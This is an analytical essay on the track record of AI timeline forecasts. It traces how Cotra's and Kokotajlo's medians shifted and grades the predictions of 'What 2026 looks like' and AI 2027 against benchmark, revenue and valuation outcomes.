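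AI agents improved faster than Cotra expected. Around the time of the dialogue, she launched a programme to fund tests of agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to reach the top scores in two to three years, as it had on MATH, an earlier set of competition problems. That would have put agents about halfway there at the end of 2024. Instead, they seemed on course to reach the top scores by early 2025, after 1 to 1.5 years. This was the main reason she shortened her timelines.

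She gave no new median but said her view was now close to Greenblatt's. He had placed himself at about the geometric mean of her 2023 median of 13 years and Kokotajlo's of 4. That is a little over 7 years, so her median for remote jobs had probably fallen by almost half. Her 2026 estimates of two to five years are for other milestones.

But she had also expected a working assistant that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before AI could do hour-long coding tasks, and it hadn't, which pulled her the other way. If both the assistants and the faster benchmark progress had come, she wrote, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's.

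Kokotajlo's record is the longest. The AI Futures Project has collected his medians since 2018, but he gave them for several different milestones.

| When | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Human-level machine intelligence |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to do 99% of remote jobs |
| January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
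| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Automated Coder |

The first row is a reconstruction, because in 2018 he gave only a 30% chance by 2040. The last row isn't comparable with the one above it. His median for the Automated Coder had been late 2029, so his forecast jumped forward by about a year and a half in three months, not the two and a half years you would get by comparing the two rows.

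By January 2025, Kokotajlo had seen AI agents do better on important tests than he expected and big new foundation models arrive more slowly, and the two surprises had roughly cancelled out. A month later he moved his forecast to 2028, mainly because of the argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. His median for AGI then moved about two and a half years later before he shortened his coding forecast in April 2026. The AI Futures Project attributed the April change partly to its switch to a newer version of METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because his group corrected its timelines model. Forecasts can therefore move by a year or two because of corrections to the measurements or models behind them.

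### The four-year and fifteen-year test

A test from November 2023 sets conditions for judging between the short and long views. The short view wins if AI assistants can stand in for machine-learning engineers within four years, by November 2027, and the long view wins if they still can't after fifteen, in November 2038. Neither condition has been met, and the first deadline is 13 months away.

In April, Kokotajlo forecast that the Automated Coder would arrive a few months after the first deadline, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved his group's dates only slightly earlier. If that milestone is the right standard, Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, would give the short view somewhat less than an even chance. The long view looks even weaker on the group's forecasts, since its model gave a nearly 90% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035.

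"Stand in for" is too vague to settle a bet for real money. An AI assistant could do most of an engineer's daily work, with a person checking it, years before a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI. The bet also has an 11-year gap in which neither side wins, and Cotra's 2023 median for remote jobs, around 2036, falls within it.

### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Astral Codex Ten described it as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" before asking Kokotajlo what he had got right and wrong.

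*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) provides something closer to a score. One reader sorted all of the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024 by hand.

| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The published totals were 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which don't match the yearly figures.)

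The share of correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 50% in the second and 44% in the third, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. Getting 19 of 35 right over three years is impressive if the predictions were surprising, but much less so if most people who followed AI closely in 2021 would have agreed with them. The count alone doesn't show which is true, and nobody asked a panel of people in 2021 which predictions they already believed. Kokotajlo also attached no probabilities to the individual predictions, so nobody can compute a Brier score.

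Grading by hand is also subjective. One prediction for 2024 was that chatbot hype would fade because most people who enjoy talking to chatbots were already using them. A commenter disagreed with the grade because they thought the prediction was completely right.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

AI 2027's writers graded their own scenario in February 2026. For each quantitative prediction about 2025, they estimated the pace of real events relative to the scenario. They averaged these paces within categories such as computing power and revenue, then combined the categories. Progress came out at 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, depending on the type of average, and they settled on roughly 65%. In a July 2026 note, they said it was "more like 75%".

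The AI Futures Project converted the pace of progress into dates by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. In the scenario, takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication in April 2025, and ends in December 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months become 32, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would last from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The project also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and adjusting for this moved its 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

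The single percentage depends partly on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group averaged the categories instead, because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power can do. This choice is reasonable, and it counts in the graders' favour that it made the scenario look worse.

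The grade for AI 2027's forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing test, depends heavily on which score is used. The scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI 2027 team found that the best result was 74.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same model 80%, or three-fifths of the gain, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic also published a higher score, based on selecting the best of several attempts at each problem.

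The test itself was also flawed. OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and said in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those audited had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. If no model could solve those fairly, the highest fair score was about 84%, just below what AI 2027 had predicted. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised scores.

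The writers also drew one of their curves incorrectly. The length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR, grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on their published graph, but 1.04 times the pace their model implied. The second figure is a fairer test of their reasoning, but readers had only the graph, so the first is a fairer test of the forecast they were given.

They scored badly on how much AI was speeding up AI research. One of the graders said in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story, so they may have predicted the rate of improvement correctly from the wrong starting point.

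Their financial predictions were fairly accurate. OpenAI's revenue run rate reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, though the company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. They thought most of their qualitative predictions were right, including that personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents spread. They conceded that one long passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it. They had also given the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. One reader objected that different companies now led in different areas, so there might be no single leader.

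The predictions for the end of 2026 are more demanding. One was that the leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue, which Anthropic had passed by July if the Reuters report is right. Another was that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion. Reuters reported on 29 September, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In a central version of the group's old model, AI would succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks of about three working weeks. It may never be possible to grade that prediction clearly, because METR considers even its simpler 50% measure unreliable above 16 hours with its present set of tasks.

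### The stories people remember

Readers know *What 2026 looks like* partly because its predictions came close to what happened. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and the scenario's reputation helped AI 2027 attract readers. Hardly anyone checks the accuracy of the stories other people wrote at the same 2021 workshop.

Suppose 50 people write five-year scenarios. Five of them are skilled and have a 40% chance of coming close, while the other 45 have a 5% chance. On average, two skilled writers and 2.25 of the others will succeed. A reader who hears only about the successes should therefore put the chance that any one of them came from a skilled writer at about 47%. That is well above the 10% of all the writers who are skilled, so a success is evidence of the writer's skill. It is much weaker evidence that writing scenarios makes people accurate, because the 46 or so people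 who missed also wrote one.

The track records of less famous forecasts look more ordinary. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) begins with a prediction that an AI-written post would get at least 30 upvotes on LessWrong in 2022. The forecaster gives himself "probably D" but admits that he hadn't looked very hard. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) covers eight major predictions from a widely read 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three as on track, which is itself a forecast, and rates the claim that openly available models would fade as clearly wrong. The other four are open or too early to grade.

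AI 2027 is a better test of Kokotajlo's forecasting than his 2021 story, because readers knew they would want to grade it before anything in it had happened. He and his colleagues predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but they were much closer than someone who expected little change. The 2023 dialogue also wasn't singled out in hindsight, since Habryka chose the three forecasters because they disagreed, and he published all their numbers at once.

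### What moved the forecasters

Erdil, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt did not credit the dialogue or a scenario with any of these changes. Greenblatt cited benchmarks, as well as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which he took as evidence that training by trial and error could scale a long way. They would all have learned of such news even if nobody had written a scenario.

Kokotajlo's written scenario did help to settle what he had believed beforehand. When Cotra took the absence of personal assistants in 2024 as a reason for longer timelines, he could check his 2021 story. In it, the age of the AI assistant begins at the start of 2026, so their absence in 2024 was consistent with his view. Without the text, he would have had to rely on his memory from three years earlier, and people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were. The story also recorded the order in which he expected things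 to happen, which a single date for AGI would not.

A plain list of predictions can expose errors just as quickly. Cotra found hers by comparing benchmark results with her expectations. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes forecasts made in mid-January of that year. By early March, the one about the length of software tasks already looked clearly too conservative. The forecast that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal later appeared wrong too, but on inspection the result was more ambiguous.

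The survey of predictions for 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the nearest thing to a comparison group. Its respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%, so they were too optimistic, as the AI 2027 team had been. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas AI 2027's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was only about 10% too low. But the two groups answered different questions, and the AI 2027 team put several months of extra work into its numbers and published in April, when part of the year was already over. The respondents also weren't a random sample of similar forecasters told not to write a scenario, and some may have written one.
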